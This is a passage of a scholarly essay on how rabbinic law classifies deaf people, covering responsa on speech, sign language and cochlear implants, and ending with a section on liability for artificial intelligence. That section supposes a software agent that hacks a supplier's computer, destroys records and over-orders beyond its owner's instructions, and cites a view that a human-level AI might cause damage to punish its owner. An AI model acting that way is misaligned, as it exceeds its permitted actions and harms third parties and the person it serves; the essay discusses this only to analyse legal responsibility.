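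The comparison also conflicts with his account of responsibility. If the Sages excluded deaf people because nobody had developed their minds, an educated deaf man should be a pikeach whether he speaks or not. If they excluded even intelligent deaf people because such people cannot be responsible, education makes no difference unless it teaches them to speak. Auerbach may have offered the comparison only to answer the *Divrei Malkiel*, without meaning to drop the requirement of speech. But the comparison is the better argument, because it identifies something that changed.

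He was also unsure whether one may break the Sabbath to prolong the life of an eighth-month baby in a country without incubators, where the baby will probably die but could have lived elsewhere. A similar doubt applies to a deaf adult who never had the chance to attend school. His status might depend on what education has done for him, or on what it can do for deaf people in general.

Despite ruling that the young man was a pikeach, Auerbach thought that a synagogue should not call him up to the Torah, because a man called to the public reading recites blessings aloud and the young man could not pronounce them properly. Like the rule that a witness must testify aloud, this restriction applies to a particular act and leaves his general capacity intact. It still excluded him from one of the main honours of synagogue life. However, Louis Isaac Rabinowitz reports in the encyclopedia entry *Deaf-Mute*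 that by his time rabbis generally accepted that a deaf boy could become bar mitzvah, the ceremony that marks a boy's coming of age, and be called up to the Torah.

Auerbach reached no fully confident conclusion. He found it extremely hard to decide a question great scholars had already debated at length, and just as hard to turn deaf people away from keeping the commandments.

### Yosef and the tenth man

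In February 1977 the district rabbinical court in Tel Aviv voted two to one against accepting a deaf-mute woman for conversion to Judaism. According to Rabinowitz, the majority held that the letter of the law treats a deaf-mute as mentally incapacitated. The case went to the supreme rabbinical court on appeal. That July the first World Congress of the Jewish Deaf met in Tel Aviv, and both of Israel's chief rabbis addressed it.

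Shlomo Goren, the Ashkenazi chief rabbi, told the congress that the Jerusalem Talmud is more lenient about deaf people than the Babylonian Talmud and that rabbis should adopt its approach. This would have let him side with one group of Sages against another without saying that the Sages were wrong. But the Babylonian Talmud normally prevails, and the later codes had followed it on deaf people for centuries.

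Yosef (1920–2013), the Sephardi chief rabbi, made a narrower proposal that was easier to adopt. In a responsum, he considered whether a deaf man could be one of the ten men in a minyan. The man had attended a special school, behaved like a pikeach and could speak a little, though not clearly. Karo's code excludes anyone who neither hears nor speaks and compares him with the shoteh and the minor.

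Yosef relied on an earlier collection of responsa, the *Nahalat Binyamin*, which addresses the same question. It notes that the requirement of ten is only rabbinic and cites the Talmud's rule that, in rabbinic matters, the law takes account of a thought that shows in a person's actions. A deaf man who has learned to put on tefillin and conduct himself properly shows by his actions that he understands. The collection concludes that the codes exclude only the ordinary cheresh, who has no da'at and whose thoughts nobody can discern from his actions.

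This supplies the argument missing from Simhah Bunim Sofer's responsum, in which a graduate of doubtful status could not be counted even though the quorum was a rabbinic requirement. It also does not affect the Talmud's ruling on divorce, because a get is a biblical matter and the rule about visible intentions does not help the deaf husband. Yosef could therefore admit the deaf man to communal prayer without having to explain why the Sages had refused to accept a deaf man's written instructions.

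Rabbi Yohanan had been discussing single acts, such as a child turning over produce to catch the dew. The argument stretches the rule well beyond that by inferring a man's general competence from his whole way of life. One could also object that a well-trained boy of ten shows his intentions when he prays, yet the code does not count him. The best reply, which depends on the factual reading, is that the boy is excluded by his age, whatever he understands, while a grown deaf man is excluded only because people assume he lacks understanding. Once his conduct disproves that assumption, nothing else disqualifies him.

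Karo's own code contains a partial precedent for assessing a cheresh individually. Three or more people who have eaten together introduce the grace after meals with a joint invitation, which is longer when there are ten. Barmash notes that Karo lets a cheresh, and even a shoteh, count toward the three or the ten if people judge that he intends to say grace. Karo nevertheless excluded the cheresh as a class from the quorum for communal prayer.

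Yosef ruled that a congregation may rely on the lenient authorities and count the deaf man toward the minyan, the quorum of ten men. With that quorum, it may recite the *kaddish*, a prayer praising God, and the *kedushah*, a proclamation of God's holiness, both of which require a minyan.

Yosef recommended one precaution when there are exactly ten worshippers, including the deaf man. Worshippers say the *Amidah*, the service's central series of blessings, silently while standing. If there is a minyan, the leader then repeats it aloud. But if the deaf man does not count, there are only nine, and the leader would be saying God's name in vain by repeating the blessings. Yosef advised the leader to skip the silent prayer and say the *Amidah* only once, aloud, with the *kedushah* included. The leader has to say the *Amidah* for himself anyway, so his blessings are not wasted whichever view is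 right.

The precaution is small, and Yosef called it only the preferable course. David infers that Yosef would permit the usual repetition under strict law. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah explains that Yosef worried about unnecessary blessings much more than most Ashkenazi authorities do. Still, in a small congregation, the deaf man would notice that the service was different when he was the tenth.

It is less clear whether the deaf man has to speak at all. Yosef's question is about a man who speaks a little, but his ruling refers simply to a deaf-mute who has attended a school, and his argument from conduct applies equally to a man who never speaks. David considers both readings and reaches no firm conclusion. Menashe Klein, whom David also quotes, required speech. He counted a deaf man with a severe stammer but not one who said nothing, however intelligent, because of Krochmal's ruling about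 the tailor.

Yosef told the congress that two former chief rabbis, Herzog and Ben-Zion Uziel, had held similar views and that people could rely on them. This fits Herzog's inclination but not his final ruling, and it conflicts with the responsum by Uziel that David quotes. Uziel wrote there that deafness is a sign of an organic defect, which shows that the person's mind is weak, and that learning to hear and speak does not remove a defect present from birth. Like Schick, he compared the deaf person's acts to those of a monkey. Yosef was therefore wrong to cite Uziel as support, unless Uziel wrote something more favourable elsewhere or Rabinowitz misreported the speech.

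Yosef's ruling could not help the woman who wanted to convert. A convert takes on the whole of biblical law, and her new status affects whom she may marry and whether her children are Jewish. The court would still have had to decide whether she had da'at at the biblical level, a question Yosef had deliberately avoided in his argument about the minyan.

### Feinstein's two responsa

Feinstein (1895–1986) first dealt with a man born deaf who received a hearing aid as an adult. With it he heard well, and he had learned to speak, though not very clearly. According to Rabbi Millman's short summary of the ruling, the difficulty is that the man does not hear by his own power, but in practice he both hears and speaks.

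Feinstein ruled that hearing through a device is not legally hearing, but that the man still has full legal capacity because he belongs with deaf people who speak. Samuel Wosner's *Shevet ha-Levi*, as David quotes it, reports that Feinstein compared the hearing aid to a microscope. The Torah forbids eating insects and worms, but not creatures too small to see without an instrument. Feinstein thought that sounds a person perceives only through a machine likewise have no legal significance.

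The *Shevet ha-Levi* objects that the two cases differ. With tiny creatures, the question is whether the Torah's ban applies to them, and nobody could have kept a ban on things too small to see. The deaf man's status depends on whether he hears, and he does hear with his hearing aid. This objection seems right if hearing matters because it lets a person learn from others, since a man who follows a conversation through a hearing aid learns the same things from it as a man with ordinary hearing. The dispute made no difference to the man in Feinstein's case, because he also spoke. It would matter to someone who heard well with a hearing aid but did not speak, because Feinstein's reasoning would still class him as a cheresh.

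According to David, Feinstein treated severe deafness as if it involved a brain impairment, and took a deaf person's ability to communicate as proof that his intellect was not limited. David objects that a hearing aid could not work if the fault lay in the brain. If David's reading of the responsum is right, Feinstein treated speech at least partly as evidence about the mind.

The later responsum, dated to the start of the Hebrew month of Iyar in 1985 (late April), takes a very different position. It states that the exclusion is a scriptural decree, which people must obey whether or not anyone can explain it, and that the legal definition of deafness does not depend on intellect or the ability to understand speech. Under this ruling, a deaf person who can say words that others easily understand is not a cheresh, but one who cannot make himself understood to most people is, even if he communicates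 fluently with his hands or in writing.

Feinstein was ill when he produced this responsum. He addressed it to his grandson Mordechai Tendler, who had told him that the subject affected many Jews. Feinstein explained that it was hard for him to compose a ruling, so he had dictated these words for others to type and publish in his name. He said they were based on what Tendler had written in his name about a year before. Tendler published the responsum after Feinstein died in 1986.

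None of this disproves that the ruling is Feinstein's, since he approved the arrangement and the central rule is clear. But his grandson may have shaped much of the exact wording. The statement about a scriptural decree is on its own line between the section title and the paragraph that gives the rule, so an editor may have added it as a summary. This matters because that line departs most sharply from the earlier responsum. The practical rules are easier to reconcile, since a man whose pronunciation is not very clear may still be easy to understand.

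The decree is also hard to find. In an online exchange in 2022, a questioner asked Abraham about Feinstein's ruling and suggested that its source was the word "man" in the Torah. Abraham replied that the word could not be the source, since it no more excludes a deaf man than a short one. In his view, the exemption follows logically from a lack of understanding, so it does not apply to someone who understands.

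An early rabbinic commentary on Exodus derives the Sabbath exemption from a verse that Lau quotes, in which God gives the Sabbath "that you may know that I am the Lord". The commentary concludes that the commandment applies only to those who have understanding, so the cheresh, the shoteh and the minor are exempt. This is as close to a scriptural source as anything the other rabbis cite, but it supports Abraham's view, because the exemption depends on what the person can know.

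Feinstein added that even a deaf person who is legally a cheresh should try to keep all the commandments, and that it would not be decent for him to use his exemption as an excuse. This appeal makes sense only if the person understands the commandments and can feel ashamed of avoiding them. Feinstein evidently did not doubt that the people he was writing about could do both.

In a ruling on another subject, which Lau cites, Feinstein explained that courts do not examine whether an ordinary person is of sound mind because they may treat someone as normal if everyone around him does. Many deaf people would easily pass that test, since their employers, neighbours and families treat them as normal. But under the 1985 responsum, a deaf person whose speech is hard to understand cannot benefit from the test.

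### How clearly a deaf person must speak

The standard of speech that rabbis expected rose as the education of deaf people improved. Halberstam had accepted even a stammer that was very hard to follow. Auerbach wanted ordinary people to be able to understand the speaker, and Feinstein's responsum of 1985 requires speech that is easy to understand. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah traces this development and attributes it to the formal reading. On that reading, a deaf person gains capacity only by counting as someone who speaks, so a rabbi has to decide what counts as speaking and will probably take ordinary speech as his model.

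The Mishnah does not support a high standard of intelligibility, since its definition of the cheresh does not specify who must understand him. A factual reading, which treats speech as evidence of a mind, would not need one either. A brother or a colleague who understands the deaf man can report what he says, and a court can check the report by questioning him through two different people.

Only deaf people have to meet the standard of clear speech, though they are likely to find it harder to meet than hearing people would. A hearing man whose speech nobody can understand is at worst a mute, and a mute who can hear is a pikeach (a legally competent person).

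A rule that speech must be easily understood is also less certain than it looks. In a single sentence, Feinstein refers both to words that are "easily" understood and to words that "most people" understand. A patient shopkeeper may follow a deaf customer without trouble while a hurried clerk does not. Formal rules are usually useful because everyone can apply them the same way, but this one requires a judgement about listeners that may vary from town to town.

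### Defending the Talmud

| Ruling | What the deaf person must show | Verdict | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzog | Schooling and evident understanding; the man in his case also spoke a little | Inclined to full capacity, but ruled doubtful | General status |
| Auerbach | Speech that ordinary people understand | Full capacity; undecided if only familiar listeners understand | All matters, but no call to the Torah if he cannot say the blessings properly |
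| Yosef | Schooling, and conduct that shows understanding | Counts toward the ten | Minyan, *kaddish* and *kedushah*, with a precaution if there are exactly ten |
| Feinstein on the hearing aid | Speech, even if not very clear | Full capacity, as a deaf person who speaks | General status |
| Feinstein in 1985 | Speech that most people easily understand | Otherwise a cheresh, whatever his intellect | General status; a cheresh should still try to keep the commandments |

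These rabbis would give different answers about the legal capacity of a deaf journalist who writes well but never speaks, mainly because they defended the Talmud against the charge of error in different ways. Herzog limited the Sages' ruling to people without modern schooling, so on his reading new facts could change the law. He would probably have left the journalist's legal status in doubt while believing that the journalist had full capacity.

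Auerbach's account of responsibility assumes that the Sages already knew some deaf people were intelligent, so by that account he would have kept the journalist in the old category. The journalist would fall outside it under the comparison with the infants, because the Sages' rule about infants depended on conditions that have since changed. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah suggests that Abraham Samuel Benjamin Sofer, who had been impressed by the pupils in Vienna, might have defended the Sages in a similar way, by saying that deaf people's nature had changed since the Sages' time.

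Yosef relied on authorities who permitted what he wanted to permit and on a rabbinic rule that allowed him to follow them, so he did not need a general theory of why the Sages had ruled as they did. If his ruling did not require speech, the journalist could complete a minyan even if a court refused to let him divorce.

Feinstein's explanation of the rule as a scriptural decree gives the Sages the strongest defense, because evidence about deaf people's minds cannot refute a rule that never relied on a claim about them. For the same reason, that evidence cannot help the journalist. He could edit the newspaper for thirty years and remain a cheresh, but a few months of successful speech training would make him a pikeach even if he understood no more than before.

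## Sign language and cochlear implants

Feinstein's 1985 responsum leaves a deaf person who communicates only by signing in the category of cheresh. By then, linguists had known for years that people who sign are using a language.

Hearing people had long thought signing was crude pantomime, or a broken version of a spoken language that could not express abstract ideas. In 1960 William Stokoe, a professor at Gallaudet, an American college for deaf students, published the first analysis of a sign language as an ordered system with its own syntax. To do this, he had to invent a way of describing signs. According to Barmash, a 1979 study by Edward Klima and Ursula Bellugi proved that sign languages are as complex, abstract and systematic as spoken ones, with a highly developed grammar.

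Barmash distinguishes signing from pantomime. Someone who mimes improvises movements, pointing at things or drawing them in the air, usually to show what he wants. A sign language has a limited set of motions that signers repeat consistently. The motions differ in the hands' position, orientation and movement relative to the body, and their meanings are as arbitrary as those of words. Children master a sign language in stages, as they do speech, and the same part of the brain controls both.

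By 1960 most rabbis already accepted that educated deaf people were intelligent. The new linguistic research was more relevant to the formal reading, under which legal capacity depends on whether a person speaks.

Acceptance of sign language spread slowly. Lau quotes the founder of a school for the deaf in Haifa, who wrote in a Hebrew encyclopaedia in 1966 that nobody now disputed that only the oral method could develop a natural language of communication.

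### The Conservative ruling

Barmash's responsum, which the Conservative movement's law committee approved unanimously on 24 May 2011, first settles the status of deaf people and then addresses what they may do by signing. Barmash declares the old classification revoked and deaf people "completely lucid". She describes the earlier law as a record of discrimination that arose because hearing people did not understand deaf people's minds. Herzog and Auerbach had worked hard to avoid saying anything like this. Because she says it, she can explain the Sages' rulings without a theory of cures or changed conditions.

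The responsum's final ruling is slightly narrower than its argument. It states that deaf people "who communicate via sign language and do not speak" no longer count as mentally incapacitated. The general revocation presumably covers a deaf adult who has never been taught to sign or speak, but Barmash does not discuss this case.

Barmash admits that there is no precedent for sign language in classical or later rabbinic literature, since no such language existed for most of that time. Following Rabbi Richie Lewis, she looks instead for places where the Sages accepted something other than speech. One is the mute husband who authorises a get by nodding. His nod replaces an instruction to the scribe, and Barmash stresses that it also reveals his intention. The other is the marriage of a cheresh by gesture, where the Sages extended the same allowance from a man whose mind nobody questioned to one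 who was both deaf and mute. She concludes that the Sages wanted communication, for which speech was only the usual means, and that a full language must be enough if a nod was.

Neither case fully supports Barmash's argument. The man who nods can hear, so he already had full capacity, and the marriage by gesture has only rabbinic force. The rabbis in Gittin also refused to let a deaf husband divorce in writing, though writing is a far better means of communication than a nod, and Barmash does not answer that passage. Her precedents show that a competent person may perform a legal act without speaking, but not that a deaf person is competent, so her argument depends on her having revoked the classification first.

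A story Lau retells suggests that the Sages knew gestures could express abstract ideas. A heretic at the emperor's court signalled to Rabbi Joshua ben Hanania that the Jews were a people whose Lord had turned His face from them. Joshua signalled back that God's hand was still stretched over them. When the emperor asked what they had signalled, the heretic could not explain Joshua's reply, and the court put him to death for conversing in signs he did not understand. But both men could hear and speak, so neither man's legal capacity was in question.

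Barmash writes that halakha requires evidence that a person understands a marriage or divorce and agrees to it, and that witnesses can see this in signing. She therefore accepts signing in both, and in the ceremonies for a newborn child.

Prayer is harder, because the rule there concerns the mouth. Under the Mishnah, someone who recites the *Shema*, the declaration of God's unity, too quietly to hear himself has still fulfilled the duty, though Rabbi Yose disagreed. Medieval authorities added that he must form the words with his lips and not merely think them. Lewis conceded that no source lets gestures replace lip movements, and treated the matter as an ethical choice about whom the community wants to include. Barmash argues that the rule is meant to help worshippers concentrate. Moving the lips does this, much as mouthing numbers helps people keep their place when counting a large pile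 of objects, and she thinks moving the hands does so even more.

The point about concentration is plausible, but the medieval authorities specified the lips, and a rule may still bind when something else would serve its purpose. The Union for Traditional Judaism, a group that broke away from the Conservative movement, holds that the rabbis knew signing as *remizah*, gesturing, and did not consider it the speech that prayer requires. It is doubtful that they are the same if *remizah* meant the improvised gestures of people who had no sign language. But even if signing is a full language, it does not meet the requirement to move the lips.

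Under Barmash's ruling, a deaf person may sign the blessings when the synagogue calls him up to the Torah, an honour that Auerbach had withheld from a young man who could not pronounce the blessings. He may also lead a congregation that prays in sign language. Hearing people who know sign language may join that congregation and need not repeat the prayers aloud.

She left open whether a signing congregation may read the Torah itself in sign, since the reader must read from the scroll. The Rabbinical Assembly's *Concurring Statement for the Teshuvah on the Status of a Heresh* (2011) considers whether signing the text is a way of reading it or a translation. It warns hearing people against assuming that the words they pronounce are the same as the text's meaning.

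The ram's horn is a different problem because the commandment requires a particular sound. Barmash does not let a deaf person blow it for others, but she thinks he can experience it through its vibrations, as people in a closed car feel the music from the car beside them.

### A wedding without God's name

Lau began his study after a couple who communicated only by signing complained that the Israeli rabbinate had offered them what they called a "second-class" wedding. Their *ketubah*, the contract that sets out a husband's obligations, differed from the usual one. The rabbi also left God's name out of the blessings, to avoid saying it in vain.

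In 2013 Lau asked marriage bureaus in several towns about their practice and found no fixed procedure. Most bureaus treated every deaf applicant as a case of doubt, even though most applicants could speak. Some allowed an ordinary wedding for applicants who spoke, however unclearly, but not for those who only signed. Israeli judges, by contrast, saw no problem with a witness who signed.

Lau put the question to leading Orthodox rabbis. Asher Weiss, the rabbi of a Jerusalem hospital, replied that the earlier authorities lived when only one deaf person in a town, or two in a family, reached full understanding. He said that the overwhelming majority now do, whether they sign or read lips. He mentioned a Jerusalem academy whose students are all deaf-mute and study the Talmud in depth, and thought they could not possibly be classed as shotim. Weiss reclassifies deaf people as a group, which Krochmal's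 principle allows.

Weiss was more cautious about the blessing before the betrothal. Some authorities regard it as praise of God, which anyone present may say. Weiss preferred the view that it belongs to the groom's commandment and that the rabbi says it on the groom's behalf. On that view, the rabbi should omit God's name if the groom cannot speak, however intelligent he is. But Weiss allowed the full blessing for couples who want it, since other authorities had permitted it.

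Yaakov Ariel, the rabbi of Ramat Gan, did not doubt the intelligence of people who sign, but he did not count them as speakers. He called their speech "not natural but artificial" and described the exclusion as formal, because halakha defines its categories by what people ordinarily do. Linguists would dispute "artificial", since deaf children pick up signing much as hearing children pick up speech. That objection does not refute Ariel if by "natural" he means the audible speech most people use.

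Ariel softened the practical effects. He compared deaf people with the blind, whom rabbinic law, by one view, obliges to keep the commandments, and he wanted the rabbi to say the full blessing at deaf people's weddings. He also preferred the ordinary ketubah to the special one, a writ from the court, because a deaf man's personal commitment binds him more firmly than a writ does. If he can bind himself to a debt in this way, he is evidently responsible for what he does, which makes the remaining bar harder to explain by anything except form.

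Weiss's ruling on competence puts deaf people on the same footing as everyone else. Lau says the same of Ariel's ruling, but this is an overstatement, because Ariel keeps deaf people in a separate category for the marriage itself. David Lau, then a chief rabbi of Israel, was less equivocal when he wrote, in a letter of 24 December 2013, that deaf people should count as intelligent for all purposes and that he was revising the instructions for marriage registrars accordingly.

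The rabbis of Tzohar have since ruled that the vast majority of deaf people today are fully competent in all matters. In their statement, which Hadran reproduces, they also appeal to human dignity, which can override rabbinic prohibitions. They argue that deaf people now live as equals everywhere else, so a lower status in the synagogue alone would humiliate them. This argument strongly supports counting a deaf man in a minyan. It gives less support for a get because the prohibition at stake is biblical, so Tzohar has to rely there on the authorities who consider deaf people competent.

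### Whether signing is speech

One can accept signing without challenging the Talmud's definition by arguing that signing is speaking, so a deaf person who signs is a pikeach even on the formal reading. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah sketches this argument as one that somebody could develop and had not found it in any ruling, but Weiss makes it in a responsum that Hadran reproduces.

Weiss asks why it should matter whether a person speaks aloud or by moving his lips and hands. A vow or an oath may require spoken words, he argues, but the definition of a cheresh is a separate matter. He builds on Halberstam, who accepted a stammer, and on Auerbach and Elyashiv, who accepted the halting speech of a deaf student. Weiss reasons that someone who signs fluently converses as easily as a man talking to his friend, so he should have the same status. He adds that he would rule this way if he were not afraid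 of his colleagues, a traditional phrase for a view that a rabbi holds but hesitates to act on.

The main objection comes from Gittin, where a deaf husband's writing did not help him. Weiss answers that people do not use writing for continuous, fluent conversation, and that the Talmud rejected only a deaf man's written yes-or-no replies. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah similarly suggests that signing is more direct than writing and, like speech, uses the body.

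The second half of Weiss's answer is weak, because Rav Kahana had described a deaf man who can "speak" by means of writing, which sounds like much more than yes and no, and the majority still refused to act on what he wrote. The first half is better, but it is less convincing now that friends hold long conversations by typing on their phones. If fluency is the test, a deaf person who types quickly should pass it too, and then little remains of the ruling in Gittin. The early teaching quoted there rules out a deaf man's gestures in divorce as well as his handwriting. A defender of signing has to reply that those gestures were not a language, and the linguists' work does help him on this point.

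Auerbach's requirement that ordinary people understand the speaker is another obstacle, since most hearing people cannot follow a signed conversation. Lau thinks it plausible that Auerbach would have accepted signing if he had seen modern research on the brain. But that research, which shows that signing is a language, does not show that ordinary people understand it. A more helpful comparison is a foreigner whose language nobody in town knows, since no rabbi would call him mute.

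In a post for The Times of Israel (2021), Ysoscher Katz, who heads the Talmud department at Yeshivat Chovevei Torah, treats sign language as a language like English or Urdu. Jews must hear the Book of Esther on the festival of Purim, and under an old principle someone who listens to the reader counts as having said the words himself. Katz proposes that someone who watches a signer should count in the same way, though he offers this as a question for his readers, not a ruling. *May One Daven in Sign Language?* (Cohen, 2023) likewise treats the silent standing prayer as a matter still to explore.

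Some communities already pray in sign language without waiting for an answer. In Jewish Journal's *Jewish Deaf Support and the Right to Community*, a temple president recounts reciting the Shema in American Sign Language at the Sabbath service during a Jewish Deaf Congress retreat in October 2022.

### Hearing through an implant

A cochlear implant lets many deaf people hear, which might seem to make the argument about speech unnecessary. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor sends it as a radio signal to a receiver under the scalp. Electrodes then stimulate the auditory nerve directly, whereas a hearing aid only makes sound louder.

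Like Feinstein's hearing aid, a cochlear implant could affect the legal capacity only of someone who does not speak. If hearing through the implant counts as hearing, a person who only signs resembles a mute who hears, and he has full capacity without speaking. However, *Cochlear Implants & Jewish Law* (Leigh 2016) describes the implant's outer part as removable. On a strict formal reading, such a person might be a pikeach only while wearing it.

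Most of the debate concerns a different question, whether someone with an implant can fulfil commandments that require hearing, such as listening to the ram's horn. Fleetwood Synagogue's *Halachic Hearing Part II* (2023) surveys the positions. Auerbach objected to hearing aids because the user hears a sound the device makes, not the original. Dr. Brama argued that this objection does not apply to an implant, which makes no sound and does the work of the ear. A Rabbi Weiss, whom the survey identifies only by surname, rejected both devices because they process sound artificially.

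Rabbi Navon argued by analogy to the law of eating that only hearing through the natural ear counts as hearing. Halakha defines eating by the taste of food in the mouth, so a patient fed through a drip has not eaten. But according to the survey, eating may be the exception, since specific sources make taste essential to it and no such sources exist for hearing.

On the other side, Rabbi Rabinowitz pointed out that the Bible says prophets "heard" voices that were only in their heads, which suggests that hearing happens in the brain. Rabbi Sternbach answered the claim that an implant is an abnormal way to hear. He argued that performing an action abnormally can invalidate it, but hearing is passive, and an implant is the normal way to hear for someone who has one. His argument is more persuasive because it does not draw a legal definition from stories about prophecy.

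Rabbinical students still discuss the disagreement. YUTorah's *Cochlear Implants, Hearing Aids, and Microphones* (2026), a lecture at Yeshiva University, connects these devices with the definition of a cheresh.

### Deaf people as the measure

An article from JTA, a Jewish news agency, recounts a Warsaw newspaper's July 1936 description of the wedding of two deaf people. The groom's friends sat around him "speaking with their fingers", but the rabbi had him stammer the betrothal formula aloud. Most of the guests could not hear it, and it was the only part of the wedding he performed in a way foreign to nearly everyone there. By Halberstam's standard, the stammer helped him because it made him a man who speaks.

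A deaf congregation began meeting at Temple Emanu-El in New York in 1907. By 1910 Samuel Cohen, a deaf man who had studied for the rabbinate, was signing the synagogue's services as they took place, and three girls in white gowns signed the hymns.

Many deaf people object to any test that measures them by how closely they resemble hearing people. For generations, schools had banned signing in order to teach speech, and when implants arrived in the early 1990s, some deaf people saw them as a continuation of that policy. The dispute later eased. The National Association of the Deaf, in a statement that Barmash quotes, points out that many people with implants still sign and belong to the deaf community. It describes deaf people, with and without implants, as successful professionals and parents who have overcome society's "misconceptions, prejudices, and discriminatory attitudes." Barmash agrees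 that valuing deaf people by how well they interact with hearing people demeans them.

This criticism applies most directly to rulings that require clear speech, but it also applies to the factual reading. A rabbi who asks a deaf man to prove his understanding before he marries requires something he would not ask of a hearing groom, even a far less thoughtful one. In response, Lau applies an ordinary rule of evidence, that whoever wants to deprive another person of a right must prove his case. He would have courts presume that a man who signs is competent, as they do with a hearing man.

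## Artificial intelligence

A court that presumes a deaf man who uses sign language is competent, as Lau proposes, doesn't have to ask whether he is a person. If a machine converses as well as he does, the court would first have to ask whether it is one. But machines also act for their owners, and somebody has to pay for the damage machines do, whether or not they are persons. The older law on damage is detailed, so it is easier to start there.

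### A program that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a baker tells a software agent, a program that carries out a task without asking about each step, to buy flour as cheaply as it can. To compare prices, the program breaks into a supplier's computer and ruins some of the supplier's records. It then orders far more flour than the baker wanted. The baker never told it to do either.

Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, argues that human beings remain responsible for what machines do. The Conservative law committee approved his responsum by eighteen votes to none, and Barmash, who had written its ruling on deaf people, voted in favour. Nevins relies on Ravina and Rav Samma, who said that a courtyard that "steals" has no obligations of its own and cannot refuse. He thinks the same is true of a machine, so whipping a self-driving car for killing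 a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for taking a goat. He compares the machine to a tool, or perhaps to an animal, and holds the person who set it to work liable.

His second ground has weakened since 2019. He was thinking mostly of programs that follow fixed rules and cannot refuse an order within their operating limits, but chatbots now decline some requests. A program trained to decline may only be doing what its makers want, but it is at least arguable that it fits Rav Samma's description of a messenger who acts if he wants to. Ravina's ground still holds, since refusing an order does not give a machine obligations.

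Both explanations concern someone who sends another to do wrong, but the baker only asked for flour. He is closer to a man whose ox does something out of character. An owner pays in full for the damage his animals ordinarily do, but only half when an ox gores without a record of goring. Once the ox has gored repeatedly, he pays in full for that too. Nevins adds that the half payment is legally a fine, which a person who confesses does not pay, so the owner of a self-driving car who reports an accident might owe nothing.

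By the same reasoning, the baker would owe the supplier half the loss, or nothing if he admitted it, until his program had repeatedly broken into computers. The comparison fits software badly in one respect, because an ox's record applies only to that ox, while thousands of shopkeepers may run identical copies of one program. If one copy has broken into a computer, it seems right to treat the owners of all the others as forewarned, which the rules about oxen do not provide for.

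Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, two Israeli rabbis, argue that a passenger who only names a self-driving car's destination is not liable for an accident he had no reason to expect, because he does not control the steering. They apply a distinction drawn by Nahmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish scholar, to explain why the Sabbath laws treat ploughing with an animal more severely than driving a loaded donkey. Nahmanides reasoned that the ploughman controls his animal like a craftsman's tool, while the donkey walks of its own accord.

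In *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology* (*Hakirah*, 2024), Grossman, who has served as a rabbinical judge, doubts Sprung and Malka's claim that nobody is liable without some fault. Nahmanides held a man liable for the damage he does when an extraordinary wind blows him off a roof, and Grossman sees no reason to treat the user of a car more leniently.

Nevins praises the two rabbis' analysis but worries about its implications. He quotes Aharon Lichtenstein (1933–2015), the head of an Israeli religious academy, who warned that a brilliant thief could commit a perfect crime by acting through a chain of indirect causes. Lichtenstein wanted the leading rabbis of the day to close this loophole.

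Nevins is more lenient about the Sabbath than about damages. He reasons that autonomous machines gather their own information and so "are not mere tools in the hand of a person". Asking one to do forbidden work on the Sabbath therefore breaks only a rabbinic rule, which can give way to illness or human dignity. In damages, the machine's independence does not excuse its user. The difference is defensible if, as he suggests following Lichtenstein, rabbis may be lenient in matters between a person and God but should be stricter when other people get hurt.

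Nevins is less definite about which human should pay. He would choose whichever of the designer, manufacturer, seller and user is most responsible for the particular act, or divide the loss among several of them. The baker chose the task, but he may have understood less than anyone else involved about how the program would carry it out.

### Agent, monkey or supervised child

The baker's program cannot be his agent in the full legal sense, because an agent needs da'at and must belong to the covenant. For the same reason, nobody could send a program to deliver a get. A purchase can still be valid if the baker's own decision is what counts, as when a courtyard acquires something for its owner, but only as far as that decision went. Nobody with da'at decided to buy the extra flour, so that part of the order would seem to be void. The seller would bear the loss, much like the shopkeeper who entrusted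 a coin to a small boy.

Nevins relies most on the case of the monkey that carries food to the Sabbath boundary. Later authorities called the work of a mere carrier "the act of a monkey". In medieval Germany and France, a husband could send a get with a non-Jewish courier if he appointed in writing a Jew at the other end to deliver it. Nevins infers that a machine may perform the middle step of a ritual if an obligated person begins and completes the ritual. A robot may bring a prayer book to a man who cannot leave his bed, but it cannot pray for him. It may also help people comfort mourners if a person begins and ends the visit.

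This works for the monkey because all that matters is whether the food arrives. If the monkey eats it, the sender has no eruv, but nobody else loses anything. The baker's program caused damage between a valid instruction and a delivery of flour. A competent person at each end can make a transaction valid without making it safe for third parties. Rav Hisda's further condition, that the sender stand and watch the animal, would help the supplier more, but following the thousands of steps a program takes in a minute is impossible for a person, unlike watching an elephant cross a field.

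Supervision works better when someone can check the product. A lawyer who has a program draft only the routine clauses of a contract divides the work much as Shmuel did for a get. Rav Huna's adult has a harder task, because he must keep a child's writing directed to one particular woman. He could not do this with a non-Jewish scribe who acts on his own mind. A program that finds its own way to a goal resembles the scribe in this respect, whether or not it has a mind, so supervision would be least effective for such programs, which are also the ones that most need it.

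An owner is still liable for an animal he leaves with a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor, and this rule may fit the baker's case better. Nevins quotes a passage that applies it to sheep grazing in someone else's field, and a later commentary explains that leaving them with one of the three amounts to leaving them unguarded. Nevins takes the passage to distinguish independent moral actors from those who are not. The machines he discusses belong to the second group, although he never equates them with the three. By extension, the baker could be said to have left his errand unguarded.

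Fire, however, is an exception. Someone who sends a fire with a deaf-mute, a minor or a mentally incapacitated person owes nothing in a human court, though he is liable in the judgment of Heaven. So even if a program is like one of the three, the supplier might be able to collect his loss from the baker, or the baker might be liable only in the judgment of Heaven.

### If the machine understands what it does

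Everything so far assumes that the machine lacks understanding. Grossman asks what would follow if it understood as much as a human being, and he begins with a dispute about slaves between the Sadducees and the Pharisees, rival Jewish parties of the Second Temple period. The Sadducees complained that the Pharisees made a man pay for damage by his ox but not for damage by his slave. They argued that a man must pay for his ox even though he has no duty to make it keep the commandments, so he should surely pay for his slave, toward whom he does have that duty. The Pharisees replied that a slave has understanding, and if his master angered him, he could burn someone's heap of grain to make the master pay.

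Grossman argues that the same might hold for a machine with human-level general intelligence. If its owner were liable for whatever it did, it could do damage to punish him. Grossman also sees no technical ground for holding its creator liable once someone else has custody of it.

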